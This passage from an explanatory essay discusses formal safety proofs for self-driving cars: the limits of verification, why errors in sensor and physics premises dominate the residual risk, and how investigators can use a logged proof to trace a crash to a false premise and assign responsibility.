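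*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that specifications are also easy to get wrong. It describes RoboGuard, in which a trusted language model translates safety rules into temporal logic and a controller adjusts a robot's plan to comply with them, even if the plan is malicious. The robot's safety therefore depends on a correct translation. In a case study of plan verification, GPT-5 usually produced formal models with correct syntax, but it remained unresolved whether they captured the intended meaning. Fixed requirements such as speed limits and work-area boundaries are easier to specify than the intent behind a new instruction.

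Even with perfect premises and unlimited computing power, a verifier cannot certify every case that complies with a policy. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves this for any fixed verifier when cases can be arbitrarily complex. It measures a case's complexity by the length of the shortest program that can produce a description of it. The result does not make a verifier's approvals unreliable, but it is another reason for a car to have a fallback when no proof arrives.

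Nobody can currently prove that a car will never harm anyone, but narrower guarantees are useful, such as a proof that the car always leaves room to stop for a stationary obstacle. That proof still depends on measurements of the brakes and the road.

### What cheaper proofs change

AI is greatly reducing the expert work needed to find proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-found proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem in theoretical computer science, with a version for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. Engineers might soon obtain a theorem that covers braking and steering together, on curved roads with several moving vehicles, without months of specialist work.

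But most of the remaining risk comes from the premises. In the earlier estimate, possible errors in the four percept premises left up to an 8 percent chance that the conclusion was false, even if all the other premises were true. A 0.1 percent chance of a mistake in the derivation raises that only to 8.1 percent, so a perfect proof checker would remove very little of the risk.

Mathematicians do not face this problem in the same form, because they define the objects they reason about. Settling the Unique Games Conjecture, for example, requires no physical measurements. Mathematicians still have to confirm that a formal statement in Lean expresses the conjecture they had in mind, but that is much easier than confirming that a formula describes a wet road.

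When deduction takes little compute, it can help expose some bad premises. Before a car goes on sale, engineers could have a prover derive thousands of consequences from its axioms and look for contradictions or absurd conclusions. The smart home that would not evacuate people at night had a fault of this kind. But a false premise can be consistent with all the car's other premises. For example, "The friction coefficient is 0.7" leads to no contradiction on an icy road if the car has no other information about the ice.

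Dickson predicted that AI would help more with proofs than with models and specifications. The proofs of 2026 support the claim that AI would help with proofs. It is less certain that AI will help less with models and specifications, because AI systems can already draft specifications, though someone still has to check whether the drafts are right.

### After an accident

If the car proves that it ought to swerve and then hits the obstacle, investigators should first check whether it swerved. If the steering motor failed, the fault lies in the execution, and every premise of the proof may still be true.

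If the car did swerve, then step 5, the prediction that a swerving car would miss the obstacle, was false. At least one of the premises behind it (P1, P2, P4, F2 and F3) must therefore be false. The prediction did not depend on P3 or the ethical axioms.

The car's recordings can narrow this down further. Suppose it had moved only 1.5 m sideways when it hit the obstacle, and the recordings confirm its speed and the 0.1 s delay. Two explanations fit the damage equally well:

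| False premise | Actual value | Recorded sideways acceleration | Time spent steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4, friction | 0.31 instead of 0.7 | 3 m/s² | 1 s |
| P2, distance | About 15 m instead of 22 m | 6.9 m/s² | 0.66 s |

An accelerometer would immediately distinguish them. More than one premise could be false, so investigators should keep checking after they find one. They also need the raw sensor data behind the formulas.

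The proof can also help explain the car's choice to passengers, courts and the public. To support that explanation, the log must show that the car found the proof before it acted and that the proof triggered the action. A program that searched for a justification after the crash could produce an equally valid proof, but it would do little to explain the choice. Investigators also need to confirm that the car was running the same software that the manufacturer gave them.

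How much detail an explanation needs depends on the fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of explanation in computing, if a program does not match its specification, it may be enough to describe the incorrect program and leave out the hardware. For example, if a programmer reversed the sign of the steering angle, the explanation would not need to describe the transistors.

Assigning responsibility is harder than finding the false premise. If P2 is false, investigators may look to the supplier of the distance sensor, and if F3 is false, to the engineers who modeled the tires. But a premise can be false even if no one was negligent. If P2 is wrong 2 percent of the time, about 200 of every 10,000 emergency swerves will start from a false distance. The people who decided that 2 percent was acceptable are responsible for that decision, and investigators can ask what evidence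 they had.

Hähnle writes that many reported software failures come from misunderstandings about where and how people would use the software, rather than from programming errors, and cites as an example the investigation of the Tempe crash, where Uber's designers had overlooked jaywalking. A logged proof attempt could have shown that the system derived no reason to brake because it predicted the wrong path for the pedestrian, but it would not have covered the operator's inattention or Uber's poor supervision.

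If every factual premise was true and the car did what the proof required, only the ethical axioms remain open to question. Suppose a car with a passengers-first rule swerves and injures a pedestrian when it could have braked. Even if the sensors, tires and prover all worked correctly, the pedestrian's lawyer can ask who chose that rule and why.
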